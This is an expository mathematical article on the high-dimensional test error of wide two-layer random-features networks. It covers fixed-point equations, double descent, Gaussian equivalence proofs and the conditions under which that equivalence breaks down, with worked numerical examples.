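# Generalisation error of wide two-layer neural networks in high dimension: the fixed-point equations and how to use them

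## The network, the error and the limit in which they are studied

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the function approximately reproduces a list of examples. Its generalisation error, or test error, is its average error on new inputs from the same source. For most networks we can only measure this error, but for some wide two-layer networks we can calculate it in advance. When the input dimension, the number of hidden units and the number of training samples all grow large in fixed proportion, the test error converges to a definite value, which we can find by solving a few equations in a few unknowns. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, solved the case in which the first layer stays random and only the second layer learns. Most later theory builds on that case or departs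 from it.

### The network and its error

The network takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d), with j running from 1 to N.

Each of the N terms is a hidden unit, and N is the width. Unit j takes the scalar product of the input with its own weight vector θ_j, applies a fixed nonlinear activation function σ, such as ReLU (σ(u) = max(u, 0)), and multiplies the result by a number a_j. The vectors θ_j form the first layer and the numbers a_j form the second. Mei and Montanari draw both the inputs and the θ_j uniformly from the sphere of radius √d, which keeps ⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d of order one as d grows.

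In the random features model, the θ_j are drawn once at random and then held fixed. Training is then linear regression on N randomly chosen functions of the input, which gives the model its name.

The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = f_d(x_i) + ε_i, where the label noise ε_i has mean zero and variance τ². The target f_d contains a linear part ⟨β, x⟩ with ‖β‖² = F1², and it may also contain a nonlinear part of variance F*². The nonlinear part is itself a random function, but one and the same function for every sample, so it differs from label noise even though it will turn out to do similar damage. Training picks the a_j that minimise

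(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + (Nλ/d) Σ_j a_j².

The second term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Gradient descent with very small steps, starting from a = 0, converges to the λ → 0 solution, and stopping it early has much the same effect as a positive λ. In Mei and Montanari's theorem, λ > 0 stays fixed while d grows, and λ can be taken to zero only afterwards. They conjecture that the resulting curve also describes the exact minimum-norm fit, but do not prove that the two limits commute.

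The test error is

R = E_x[(f_d(x) − f(x))²],

an average over a fresh input x only. It compares the network with the noiseless target; anyone who wants the error on noisy labels adds τ². R still depends on which samples and which θ_j happened to come up. In the limit this dependence disappears, because R concentrates around its mean, so one number describes nearly every large network of a given shape.

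### Why freeze the first layer

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random features in 2007 to make kernel methods cheaper. Kernel ridge regression compares inputs through a similarity function K(x, x′) and has to handle a matrix with one entry for every pair of training samples. If K has the form

K(x, x′) = E_θ[σ(⟨θ, x⟩/√d) σ(⟨θ, x′⟩/√d)],

then an average over N random draws of θ approximates it, and fitting the a_j amounts to kernel regression with the approximate kernel. How wide the network should be then becomes a question about how well a finite average can replace an expectation.

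The other reason concerns networks in which both layers are trained but the weights barely move. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, expand such a network to first order around its initial weights. If the derivatives of the outputs change little over the distance the weights must move to fit the data, the full network has a solution close to that of the linear approximation. Several proofs also show that the two models stay close throughout training and agree on fresh inputs as well as on the training set. For a two-layer network, the expansion gives two groups of features. Moving a_j contributes σ(⟨θ_j, x⟩), and moving θ_j contributes σ′(⟨θ_j, x⟩) times the input vector. The random features model keeps only the first group. Misiakiewicz and Montanari expect the two groups to behave alike when their parameter counts match (N for the first group,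 Nd for the second), though their results only partly confirm this.

A network with frozen first-layer weights cannot learn features. Its N units span a space of functions of dimension N, while the polynomials of degree ℓ in d variables need roughly d^ℓ/ℓ! dimensions, so most nonlinear targets are out of reach without enormous width. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that when the smaller of N and n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and N and n are well separated, the model learns only the best degree-ℓ polynomial approximation to the target. A network that can turn its first-layer vectors towards the directions that matter does not have this restriction. The standard example is a target that varies along only one direction of the input space, which training with nearly immobile weights fails to learn. The calculation for frozen features is therefore exact, but only for a limited kind of network.

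### The proportional regime

In the proportional regime N, n and d go to infinity together, with N/d → ψ1 and n/d → ψ2, where ψ1 and ψ2 are finite and positive. A network with 1,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and 3,000 samples corresponds to ψ1 = 2 and ψ2 = 3.

Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs. In textbook statistics, d stays fixed as n grows, and the sample covariance XᵀX/n converges to the true covariance. For inputs with independent standard coordinates, the true covariance is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1. This convergence fails when d grows with n, as Liao and Mahoney (2025) stress in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*. Each entry of the sample covariance is still close to its expected value, but the small errors in its d² entries add up. The eigenvalues spread over the interval from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For n = 3d, this interval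 runs from about 0.18 to 2.49, and it does not narrow as n and d grow at that ratio.

In another familiar limit, n and d stay fixed and the width N goes to infinity. The random kernel then converges to K and the network becomes kernel regression. This simplifies the analysis, but N drops out, so the limit cannot describe networks whose width is comparable to the number of samples. In the proportional regime, the matrix of feature products does not converge to its expectation, but certain scalar summaries of it do converge, among them normalised traces and the quadratic forms uᵀBu for a fixed vector u. Liao and Mahoney build their treatment on this fact. The test error is a combination of such scalars, so it has a deterministic limit even though the matrices it is computed from stay random.

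In this regime, n and N are only proportional to d, so there are enough samples and units to learn the linear part of the target but far too few to learn the quadratic part, which has about d²/2 coefficients. The test error therefore cannot fall below the variance F*², whatever the values of ψ1 and ψ2.

### Double descent

Statistics courses teach that test error traces a U as a model gains parameters: it falls while the model is too simple and rises once the model starts fitting noise. But deep networks often have more parameters than samples and can fit even random labels perfectly, yet still predict well when trained on real ones. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal proposed a curve that combines the two observations and called it double descent. The error follows the U up to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the width at which the network first fits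 the training data exactly (N = n for squared loss), and then falls again, often below the bottom of the U. They found this curve in random forests as well as in random features models. Mei and Montanari show an example with ReLU units, a linear target, no label noise and n = 3d. With λ = 10⁻⁸ the simulated error spikes at N = 3d and then declines as the width grows, and averages over 20 runs at several values of d lie on the theoretical curve. With λ = 10⁻³ the spike is much smaller. This spike is harder to explain than the one in ordinary linear regression, which comes entirely from label noise.

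### Overlaps

Ordinary linear regression already contains the main ideas, and the algebra fits on a page. Remove the hidden layer and suppose y = ⟨β, x⟩ + ε, where x has independent standard Gaussian coordinates. A fitted vector β̂ makes the error ⟨β̂ − β, x⟩ on input x. Squaring and averaging over x gives

R = ‖β̂ − β‖² = F1² − 2M + Q, where M = ⟨β̂, β⟩ and Q = ‖β̂‖².

The fitted vector has d components, but the error depends on them only through M, which measures alignment with the true vector, and Q, the squared length. Physicists call such quantities overlaps or order parameters. If M and Q converge as d grows, the error does too, and we can compute its limit from the limits of M and Q without describing the whole random vector.

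The same reduction works for the network. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) treats the target's output and the network's output on a fresh input as a pair of correlated Gaussian variables in the limit. Three numbers determine their covariance: the squared size of the target, an M and a Q. The error again takes the form above for regression with squared loss, but is a different function of the same three numbers for classification.

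### A first fixed-point equation

To find M and Q for ridge regression, let β̂ minimise Σ_i (y_i − ⟨b, x_i⟩)² + rd‖b‖² over b. The solution is β̂ = GXᵀy/d with

G = (XᵀX/d + rI)⁻¹.

The resolvent of a matrix A at a complex number ξ is (A − ξI)⁻¹, so G is the resolvent of A = XᵀX/d at ξ = −r. The normalised trace of the resolvent, as a function of ξ, is the Stieltjes transform of A. Everything below depends on its value at ξ = −r, which is m = (1/d)Tr G.

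Informally, one finds m by leaving out one sample at a time. Multiplying G by its own inverse gives the identity matrix. Taking the normalised trace of that statement, and writing XᵀX as the sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, gives

1 = rm + (1/d) Σ_i x_iᵀGx_i/d.

The awkward feature of the sum is that G depends on x_i. Let G_i be the same inverse computed without sample i, and let q_i = x_iᵀG_i x_i/d. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after the addition of a single term x_i x_iᵀ/d, turns x_iᵀGx_i/d into q_i/(1 + q_i). Now x_i and G_i are independent. The quadratic form q_i averages over d independent coordinates, so it lies close to (1/d)Tr G_i, and deleting one sample out of n shifts that trace only by an amount of order 1/d. Hence q_i ≈ m for every i. The sum has n equal terms, so 1 = rm + ψ2 m/(1 + m), or

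m = 1/(r + ψ2/(1 + m)).

This is a fixed-point equation of the form m = F(m). Liao and Mahoney give the same argument for inputs with a general covariance, along with the concentration inequality that makes the step q_i ≈ m rigorous. For r > 0 the equation is a quadratic with exactly one positive root, which is the solution to take.

One can solve the equation by guessing a value for m, substituting it into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. With r = 0 and ψ2 = 3, the rule is m ← (1 + m)/3. Starting from m = 1, it gives 0.667, 0.556, 0.519, 0.506, 0.502 and so on, converging to 0.5. Each step divides the distance to 0.5 by three.

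At r = 0 and n > d, this value of m is enough to determine the test error. The estimate is β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, so the error comes only from the noise and is τ²Tr(XᵀX)⁻¹ = τ²m on average. With three samples per dimension, the test error is therefore 0.5τ². The fixed-d argument would replace XᵀX/d by ψ2 times the identity and give m = 1/3, an error of 0.333τ². The difference comes entirely from the factor 1 + m, which accounts for the noticeable effect of each sample on its own prediction. It is already visible at small d. For Gaussian inputs, a classical formula gives the exact average of Tr(XᵀX)⁻¹ as d/(n − d − 1), which is 0.526 for d = 10 and n = 30, and 0.503 for d = 100 and n = 300.

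With a positive penalty the signal part matters too. Because Gaussian inputs favour no direction, ⟨β, Gβ⟩ is close to F1²m, and this gives M = F1²(1 − rm). Q also needs the trace of G², m₂ = (1/d)Tr G², which is minus the derivative of m with respect to r and so costs no new calculation. Collecting terms,

R = r²F1²m₂ + τ²(m − rm₂).

With F1² = τ² = 1 and ψ2 = 3 again, the fit without a penalty has M = 1, Q = 1.5 and an error of 0.5. With r = 1, the fixed point is m = 0.303, M and Q both equal 0.697, and the error drops to 0.303. The fit loses some of its alignment with β, but the penalty removes far more of the surplus length that came from noise.

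The same equation gives a peak in the error at n = d. At r = 0 and ψ2 > 1 its solution is m = 1/(ψ2 − 1), so with 10% more samples than dimensions the error is 10τ². At ψ2 = 1 the iteration becomes m ← 1 + m and diverges. When ψ2 < 1, infinitely many vectors fit the data exactly. Liao and Mahoney give the error of the shortest one as F1²(1 − ψ2) + τ²ψ2/(1 − ψ2), which equals 0.5F1² + τ² at n = d/2. As n grows, the noise term rises to infinity at n = d and then falls, so extra data makes the prediction worse just below n = d. In their simulations with 512-dimensional inputs, a very small penalty leaves a tall peak at n = d, and a larger one mostly removes it.

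### Where the theory came from

The language of overlaps comes from statistical physics. For decades physicists have studied learning by having one network, the teacher, generate labels from which another, the student, learns. They calculate the student's typical error rather than bounding the worst case, as computer scientists would. Their main tool, the replica method, is not rigorous, although mathematicians have since proved many of its predictions. As Gerace and colleagues point out, most of this work covered networks with only a few hidden units, so until recently it did not cover the wide networks now used in practice.

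The resolvent comes from random matrix theory, which began with John Wishart and Eugene Wigner. The equation for m is a form of the one Vladimir Marčenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. The classical theory dealt mostly with eigenvalues, but a test error also depends on how the eigenvectors align with the target. Symmetry removes that dependence in the isotropic example, which is largely why the example is short.

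A group of papers on interpolation from around 2019 prompted this work. Trevor Hastie, Andrea Montanari, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani, and separately Belkin, Hsu and Ji Xu, derived the double descent curve for linear regression. Mei and Montanari observe that these linear models reproduce the peak but miss much of what is seen in neural networks. The number of parameters is tied to the input dimension, so widening the model also changes the problem. The lowest error falls on the underparametrised side unless a suitable mismatch between model and target is built in, and some ridge penalty always gives a lower error than none. Hastie and his co-authors also computed the noise-driven part of the error for random features as λ → 0. Their calculation reproduces the divergence at N = n, but it contains no target function, so it cannot be used to tell whether a wide network learns anything.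 Mei and Montanari included a target function and obtained the full error for every λ > 0.

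## Replacing the nonlinear features by Gaussian ones

The calculation for linear regression relied on inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates. A hidden layer turns the d coordinates of x into N features σ(⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d), which are not Gaussian and depend on one another because they share the same x. In the proportional regime, however, replacing these features with Gaussian variables that have the same mean and covariance does not change the limiting training and test errors. This result, known as Gaussian equivalence, reduces the network to linear regression on correlated Gaussian inputs.

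### Three constants for the activation function

For a random input, ⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d behaves like a standard normal variable G. It is therefore convenient to expand σ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. The first four are He_0(u) = 1, He_1(u) = u, He_2(u) = (u² − 1)/√2 and He_3(u) = (u³ − 3u)/√6. With this scaling, E[He_k(G)He_l(G)] equals 1 if k = l and 0 otherwise, and

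σ(u) = Σ_k μ_k He_k(u), where μ_k = E[σ(G)He_k(G)].

The proportional regime needs only three numbers from this expansion. The mean is μ0 = E[σ(G)], the coefficient of the linear part is μ1 = E[Gσ(G)], and μ* lumps together everything of degree two and higher:

μ*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1² = μ2² + μ3² + …

For ReLU the integrals are easy, because σ(G) equals G half of the time and 0 otherwise. This gives μ0 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, μ1 = 1/2 and E[σ(G)²] = 1/2, so

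μ*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 = (π − 2)/(4π) ≈ 0.0908.

Most of that is quadratic, since μ2² = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.0796.

The ratio ζ = μ1/μ* compares the linear part of the activation with its nonlinear part. For ReLU, ζ² = π/(π − 2) ≈ 2.752. The limiting test error that Mei and Montanari derive depends on the activation only through ζ and the rescaled penalty λ̄ = λ/μ*². Multiplying σ by a constant does not change ζ. Their paper prints ζ as μ1²/μ*² in two places, but the fixed-point equations are consistent only with μ1/μ*.

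The theorem excludes the cases μ1 = 0 and μ* = 0. An even activation such as σ(u) = u² has μ1 = 0, so its features carry no linear information about x. A linear activation has μ* = 0, so the model is just linear regression after a random change of coordinates.

### The replacement and why it is plausible

The replacement for the j-th feature is

u_j = μ0 + μ1⟨θ_j, x⟩/√d + μ*w_j,

where the w_j are independent standard normal variables, drawn afresh for every unit and every input. The first two terms are the start of the Hermite expansion. In the real network, the remainder of the expansion is a fixed function of x, with no randomness of its own. The replacement treats it as pure noise of the same variance.

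To see why this might work, compare two units j and l. Write c = ⟨θ_j, θ_l⟩/d for the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. For Gaussian inputs, the covariance of the two features is exactly

μ1²c + μ2²c² + μ3²c³ + …

Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with c of order 1/√d. The replacement keeps the term in c and drops the others, so it leaves out a correlation of order c², or 1/d, between the nonlinear remainders. For ReLU with d = 100, a typical c is 0.1. The linear term is then 0.025, the quadratic term is 0.0008, and the correlation between the two remainders is about 0.009. Mei and Montanari's heuristic explanation is that remainders with the right mean and variance and almost no correlation should behave as if they were independent.

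The error from the replacement depends on the norm of the whole N × N matrix it discards. Small entries do not guarantee a small norm, because many small errors can add up, as they do in a sample covariance matrix. The entries of the matrix of c² are all positive, with average 1/d. This average affects only the direction in which all units change together, where it merges with the contribution of μ0. The remainder fluctuates around zero with size 1/d, and a random matrix of that kind has norm of order √N/d, which goes to zero when N is proportional to d. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the precise statement that, for every degree from two upwards, the matrix converges in norm to the identity, apart from that one direction in degree two. The linear term survives because its entries are of order 1/√d, which gives a norm of order one.

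Mei and Montanari first worked with the nonlinear features directly. When they went back over the proof, they noticed that a Gaussian model leads to the same formula. They then simulated the Gaussian model with the ReLU constants, d = 100, n = 300 and noise variance 0.5. The averages over 20 runs lie on the curve they had computed for the real network.

The replacement also shows what the overlaps are in a network. For fixed output weights a_j and an activation with μ0 = 0, the output Σ_j a_j u_j is Gaussian, and its covariance with the linear target and its variance are

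M = μ1⟨β, Σ_j a_jθ_j⟩/√d and Q = μ1²‖Σ_j a_jθ_j‖²/d + μ*²Σ_j a_j².

The error on a linear target is F1² − 2M + Q, as in linear regression. The new term is μ*²Σ_j a_j², which appears because each output weight adds some of its unit's nonlinear remainder to the prediction, and this remainder does not help predict a linear target.

### The nonlinear part of the target acts as noise

The same counting applies to the target. Suppose the target contains x_1, the first coordinate of the input. Its covariance with feature j is μ1θ_j1/√d, where θ_j1 is the first coordinate of θ_j. The squares of these covariances sum to about μ1²N/d over all units, which stays of order one. For a quadratic component He_2(x_1), the covariance with feature j is μ2θ_j1²/d, and the squares sum to about 3μ2²N/d², which vanishes. With ReLU units, d = 100 and N = 200, the two sums are 0.5 and 0.005. Together, the features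 are almost uncorrelated with the quadratic component, so regression on them cannot recover it.

This leads to the form of Mei and Montanari's main theorem. The test error converges to

F1²·B + (F*² + τ²)·V + F*²,

where B and V are functions of ψ1, ψ2, ζ and λ̄ that the fixed-point equations determine. The nonlinear part of the target does damage twice. During training its variance F*² adds to the label noise τ² and disturbs the fit. On a fresh input the network then fails to predict any of it, which costs another F*².

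The theorem assumes that the nonlinear part is a random function with no preferred direction, for example a quadratic form ⟨x, Ax⟩ whose matrix A has independent Gaussian entries, minus its mean. Real targets are fixed functions, and many depend on a few directions. Mei and Montanari tested this gap by simulation, with three targets whose linear part has variance 1 and whose noise and nonlinearity together have variance 0.5:

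- x_1, with label noise of variance 0.5;
- x_1 + (x_1² − 1)/2, with no noise;
- x_1 + x_1x_2/√2, with no noise.

If we measure the error against the labels, and so include the noise in the first target, the formula gives the same value for all three targets. In simulations with ReLU units, d = 100, n = 300 and penalties of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, the three errors were very close across a range of widths. The second target is a deterministic function of a single coordinate, which is very unlike a random isotropic function, so the agreement is good evidence that the random-function assumption serves only to simplify the proof.

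### Hu and Lu's proof for general losses

Ridge regression has an explicit formula for the output weights, so random matrix theory can handle the nonlinear features directly. Logistic regression and most other methods have no such formula. Several groups, including Gerace and colleagues in their replica calculation, assumed that Gaussian equivalence also holds for these methods and calculated with the Gaussian model. Hu and Lu (2020) proved this assumption for a large class of problems in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*.

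Hu and Lu work in the proportional regime with Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian first-layer weights, and labels that are a function of ⟨β, x⟩ for a fixed vector β. The loss must be convex in the prediction and have three derivatives. The squared and logistic losses are allowed, but the hinge loss of support vector machines is not. The penalty must be strongly convex, as the ridge penalty is. The activation must be an odd function with three bounded derivatives, so tanh qualifies but ReLU does not. Hu and Lu consider this last condition a limitation of the proof. In a ReLU simulation with d = 200 and n = 600, averaged over 100 trials, the network and the Gaussian model have nearly the same error. Because the labels may be any function of ⟨β, x⟩ with at most polynomial growth, the theorem also covers targets like the second one in the list above, provided the activation is smooth and odd.

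The proof swaps the feature vectors of the training samples one at a time. Let Φ_k be the minimum of the training objective when the first k samples have Gaussian features and the remaining n − k have the original ones. Then Φ_0 is the minimum for the network and Φ_n is the minimum for the Gaussian model. For the total change to be small, each of the n swaps can change the expected value of any smooth function of Φ_k/N by only a small fraction of 1/n. Up to logarithmic factors, Hu and Lu bound the change per swap by N^(−3/2), and therefore the total change by order N^(−1/2).

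To bound a single swap, take sample k out entirely and fit the network to the other n − 1 samples. Let p be this network's prediction on sample k. Putting the sample back raises the minimum by approximately

min_z { ℓ(z; y) + (p − z)²/(2γ) },

where y is the label, z is the new prediction on the sample, and γ measures how easily one sample can shift its own prediction. The derivation of the equation for m used the same device. With ℓ = (z − y)²/2, the expression equals (y − p)²/(2(1 + γ)), and 1 + γ corresponds to the factor 1 + m in that equation. The number γ is a quadratic form in the feature vector, and it concentrates around the same value for both kinds of features. A difference between Φ_{k−1} and Φ_k can therefore come only from the joint distribution of p and the label.

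Because sample k was left out, the fitted weights do not depend on it, and p is a weighted sum of N weakly dependent features with weights fixed in advance. A central limit theorem then makes p and ⟨β, x⟩ approximately jointly Gaussian, with the covariances that the replacement gives. Sebastian Goldt and co-authors had already proved a theorem of this type, without the restriction to odd activations. Hu and Lu explain that it does not by itself imply equal errors, because the trained weights depend on the training features, and training on the original features gives different weights from training on the Gaussian ones. The swapping argument solves this problem, but it needs a version of the central limit theorem with an explicit error bound. Hu and Lu derive one by Stein's method, which uses a differential equation to measure the distance to the normal distribution. The bound grows with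 the largest weight, because a sum with one dominant term has a distribution close to that term's. Hu and Lu therefore also have to show that no weight becomes large.

This settles the training error, because Φ_k is a minimum of the training objective. The test error depends on M and Q at the minimiser, which is a different matter. Hu and Lu get at them by changing the objective slightly. Let L(ε) be the minimum, divided by N, after adding εNQ to the objective, and let Q̂ be the value of Q at the original minimiser. Inserting the original minimiser into the changed objective gives L(ε) ≤ L(0) + εQ̂ and L(−ε) ≤ L(0) − εQ̂ for every ε > 0. Rearranged,

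(L(ε) − L(0))/ε ≤ Q̂ ≤ (L(0) − L(−ε))/ε.

If the limit of L is differentiable at 0, both bounds converge to L′(0), and so does Q̂. The swapping argument also applies to the changed objective, so the network and the Gaussian model have the same limiting L and hence the same Q. Adding a second term to the objective gives M in the same way. By stationarity, one can differentiate a minimum with respect to an outside parameter using only the objective's explicit dependence on that parameter, ignoring how the minimiser moves. This requires the extra assumption that the limit of L exists and is differentiable, but one has to check this only for the Gaussian model.

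The trained network's outputs are Gaussian on fresh inputs but not on the training samples, because the weights have adapted to those samples. Hu and Lu plot the training outputs of a tanh network with d = 600, N = 900 and n = 1,800 under the logistic loss. The histograms differ visibly from the normal curve, and the difference grows as the penalty shrinks. This is compatible with Gaussian equivalence, since the training outputs of the Gaussian model have the same non-Gaussian distribution.

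### Losses that are not convex

Hu and Lu's proof requires strong convexity to control how far the minimiser moves at each swap. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, do not assume it. They move continuously from the original features to Gaussian ones through the feature matrices sin(t)X + cos(t)G, and bound the change in a smoothed version of the minimum without tracking the minimiser. Their theorem allows non-convex losses and applies to both random features and the first-order expansion of a two-layer network around its initial weights.

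Saeed and Montanari replace convexity with a condition on the weight vectors. They define a domain of Gaussianity as a set of weight vectors a for which the weighted sum of one sample's features is approximately normal, uniformly over the set. If the minimisation is restricted to such a set, or if the minimiser lies in one, the minimum training error is the same as for Gaussian features. The same result for the test error requires further conditions.

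A simple example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let every input coordinate be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and fit a unit vector a with a loss that is zero exactly when ⟨a, x⟩ is +1 or −1. The vector a = (1, 0, …, 0) has zero loss on every sample. For Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance and enough samples per dimension, no unit vector has a loss near zero. The projections of the ±1 inputs onto most directions look Gaussian, but minimising the loss selects a direction for which they do not. Saeed and Montanari show that this is essentially the only way equivalence can fail in their setting. This failure is unlikely for a network with many units of comparable output weight, which is consistent with the role of the largest weight in Hu and Lu's bound.

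### Resolvents and complex-valued features

Two papers from 2026 extend the equivalence beyond training and test errors. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Local Law for Non-Separable Sample Covariance Matrices*, prove it for the resolvent. Let K be the sample covariance matrix of centred features. For any two fixed unit vectors u and v, they show that uᵀ(K − ξI)⁻¹v is close to uᵀΠ(ξ)v, where Π(ξ) is a deterministic matrix that depends only on the covariance of the features. The approximation holds for complex ξ so close to the real axis that the resolvent almost distinguishes individual eigenvalues. Because u and v are arbitrary, the result covers both eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and test errors depend on both. Earlier laws of this strength required features of the form Σ^(1/2)w, where w has independent entries, and nonlinear random features do not have that form. The result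 also extends to sufficiently smooth functions of K, including the filter that early-stopped gradient descent applies.

Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, treats networks whose inputs, weights and activations are complex numbers, as in some signal-processing applications. A complex activation f(h) can respond both to h and to its conjugate h̄, so the replacement needs two linear terms:

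f(h) ≈ μ + c₁h + c₂h̄ + noise.

The real and imaginary parts of the noise may have unequal variances or be correlated. If f applies ReLU to the real and imaginary parts separately, and h has a circularly symmetric distribution, then c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ = 0, and the structure is the same as in the real case. If f returns the ReLU of the real part alone, then c₁ = c₂ = 1/4 and the second term is needed. Kanazawa proves that the eigenvalue distributions of the feature covariance matrix and of its Gaussian counterpart have the same limit, under a condition that makes h circularly symmetric. The complex version is still a conjecture for training and test errors.

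### Failure when samples and units number d²

The argument for discarding the quadratic terms assumed that N is proportional to d. If N and n are instead both of order d², the discarded matrix has norm √N/d, which no longer vanishes. There are also enough samples to estimate the d(d + 1)/2 coefficients of a quadratic function, so the network learns the quadratic part of the target. A Gaussian model for this regime has to keep the quadratic terms. It assigns an independent Gaussian variable to each He_2(x_i) and each product x_ix_j, and treats only terms of degree three and above as noise. All means and covariances are still correct.

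Wen and colleagues tested this model with ReLU features, d = 50, n/d² = 0.5 (so n = 1,250) and a penalty of 10⁻³. Their single-direction target is 1 + 2He_2(v) + He_3(v), where v = ⟨e, x⟩ for a fixed unit vector e. Their other target has quadratic and cubic parts with the same variances, but spreads them at random over all quadratic and cubic polynomials of the input. The Gaussian model gives identical predictions for the two targets. They trained with either the squared or the hinge loss, and tested with either the squared loss or the 0–1 loss, which counts misclassified inputs. The Gaussian prediction was correct for the random polynomial in all four combinations, but for the single-direction target only when the training and test losses were both squared.

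Regression on all quadratic polynomials, without any hidden units, shows where the discrepancy comes from. Suppose the target is He_2(v). The fitted function is then αHe_2(v) plus a remainder spread over so many directions that its output is Gaussian. The first term is a shifted and scaled chi-squared variable, however large d is. A random quadratic target is instead a sum of many small independent contributions, so the central limit theorem makes it normal. The squared error involves only means and covariances, so it is the same for both targets. Other losses depend on the shape of the distribution. He_2(v) has the mean and variance of a standard normal variable, but it is negative whenever |v| < 1, which happens 68% of the time. A Gaussian model puts this fraction at 50% and therefore gets the classification error wrong.

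The effect is visible in the network's output. In a second experiment, with σ(u) = u², N/d² = 0.5, n/d² = 1 and squared loss, Wen and colleagues plotted the distribution of the trained network's output on test inputs. It was close to Gaussian for the random target and clearly non-Gaussian for the single-direction target.

### The conditional Gaussian model

The remedy that Wen and colleagues propose is to leave the troublesome direction alone and make everything else Gaussian. For a target that depends on v = ⟨e, x⟩, let r_j = ⟨θ_j, e⟩/√d be the component of unit j's weight vector along e, scaled to unit length. The conditional Gaussian model replaces the j-th feature by

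μ0 + μ1r_jv + μ2r_j²He_2(v) + (Gaussian terms independent of v).

The labels keep their exact dependence on v. The only non-Gaussian addition is the term with He_2(v). Each coefficient r_j² is about 1/d, but all units share the same He_2(v), and over N units the squared coefficients sum to about 3N/d². This sum is of order one when N is of order d², but it vanishes in the proportional regime, where N is of order d, so the usual replacement and the original result remain valid there.

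If the target depends on s directions, the model needs s(s + 1)/2 non-Gaussian terms, one for each quadratic polynomial in those directions. This number is small compared with N, so the tools for Gaussian problems still work, and the number of scalar unknowns that determine the errors grows only like s². If the target has no such directions, or if both losses are squared, the predictions reduce to those of the plain Gaussian model.

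The conditional model matches the simulations in all four combinations of losses. It also gives the right interpolation threshold for classification, which is the smallest width at which some choice of output weights classifies every training sample correctly. With d = 50 and n/d² = 0.45, the observed threshold agrees with the conditional model's prediction but not with the plain Gaussian model's.

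The theorem behind these predictions does not cover all the experiments. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a polynomial activation, a smooth convex loss, and a linear coefficient μ1 that shrinks slowly as d grows. Wen and colleagues describe the last condition as technical. The theorem does not apply to ReLU or the hinge loss, so the evidence for those cases is numerical.

Even in the proportional regime, the replacement can fail if it is applied to the wrong quantity. Suppose the labels depend on x through He_2(v). The signal should then be v, which is Gaussian, with the label computed from it afterwards, as in Hu and Lu's theorem. Treating He_2(v) as the signal and replacing it, along with the features, by a Gaussian variable of variance 1 gives wrong answers because He_2(v) is not Gaussian.

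### Inputs that break the replacement

The inputs so far have been Gaussian or uniform on a sphere, apart from the example with ±1 coordinates. Fan and colleagues give a simple distribution for which equivalence fails even without a hidden layer. Let x = κz, where z is a standard Gaussian vector and κ is a random number independent of z with E[κ²] = 1. This x has the same mean and covariance as z, and its projections have light tails if κ is bounded. But its squared length is close to κ²d, which varies from sample to sample however large d is.

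The leave-one-out calculation for linear regression shows how much this matters. The quadratic form q_i is now close to κ_i²m instead of m, and without a penalty the fixed-point equation becomes

1 = ψ2·E[κ²m/(1 + κ²m)].

Let κ² be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, and take three samples per dimension, as before, with squared loss. The solution is m ≈ 0.673, so the test error is about 0.673τ², against 0.5τ² for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Restricting to squared losses makes the Gaussian prediction hold in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but the prediction still fails for inputs of varying length.

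Data that fall into clusters raise a similar problem. Reviewing earlier work on mixtures of Gaussians, Wen and colleagues report that a single Gaussian with matching covariance predicts the errors correctly when the labels are random. It can fail when the target is correlated with the cluster structure or when the clusters have different covariances. Using one Gaussian per cluster is a natural fix, but it doesn't always work either. For some mixtures, training with the squared loss gives statistically the same classifier as training on the Gaussian mixture, but the classifier's error on the real data is different. Much less is known about heavy-tailed models, in which single very large entries can dominate a sum. Kanazawa notes that Alice Guionnet and Vanessa Piccolo found distinct behaviour in these models in 2026.

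### Checking a particular network

For a network of finite size, the ratios N/d and N/d² are both finite, so we can't tell from the data which limit applies. A reasonable first check is to compare N and n with d(d + 1)/2, the number of quadratic coefficients. In Mei and Montanari's simulation with three targets, there are 5,050 coefficients and n = 300, which is far too small for the network to learn the quadratic part. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, n = 1,250 is close to the number of coefficients, 1,275.

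A more direct test is to standardise the trained network's outputs on fresh inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 and average their fourth powers. A normal variable gives 3, whereas He_2(v) gives 15. For polynomials of a single Hermite degree in Gaussian inputs, the fourth moment theorem guarantees that the distribution converges to the normal one if and only if the fourth moment converges to 3. A real network's output mixes several degrees, so a value near 3 does not prove that the equivalence holds, though a value well away from 3 is still a warning that it may fail. The inputs must be fresh because the outputs on the training set are non-Gaussian even when the equivalence holds. For inputs of unknown origin, one should also check that ‖x‖²/d is nearly constant across samples, as it should be if the coordinates have been standardised and are only weakly dependent.

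The most reliable check requires one more simulation. One draws Gaussian features u_j with the same θ_j and the same constants μ0, μ1 and μ*, computes the labels from the same x, trains with the same loss and penalty, and compares the test error with that of the nonlinear features. This works for any loss and distinguishes an error in the replacement from an error in solving the resulting equations.

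## Deriving the fixed-point equations from a block matrix

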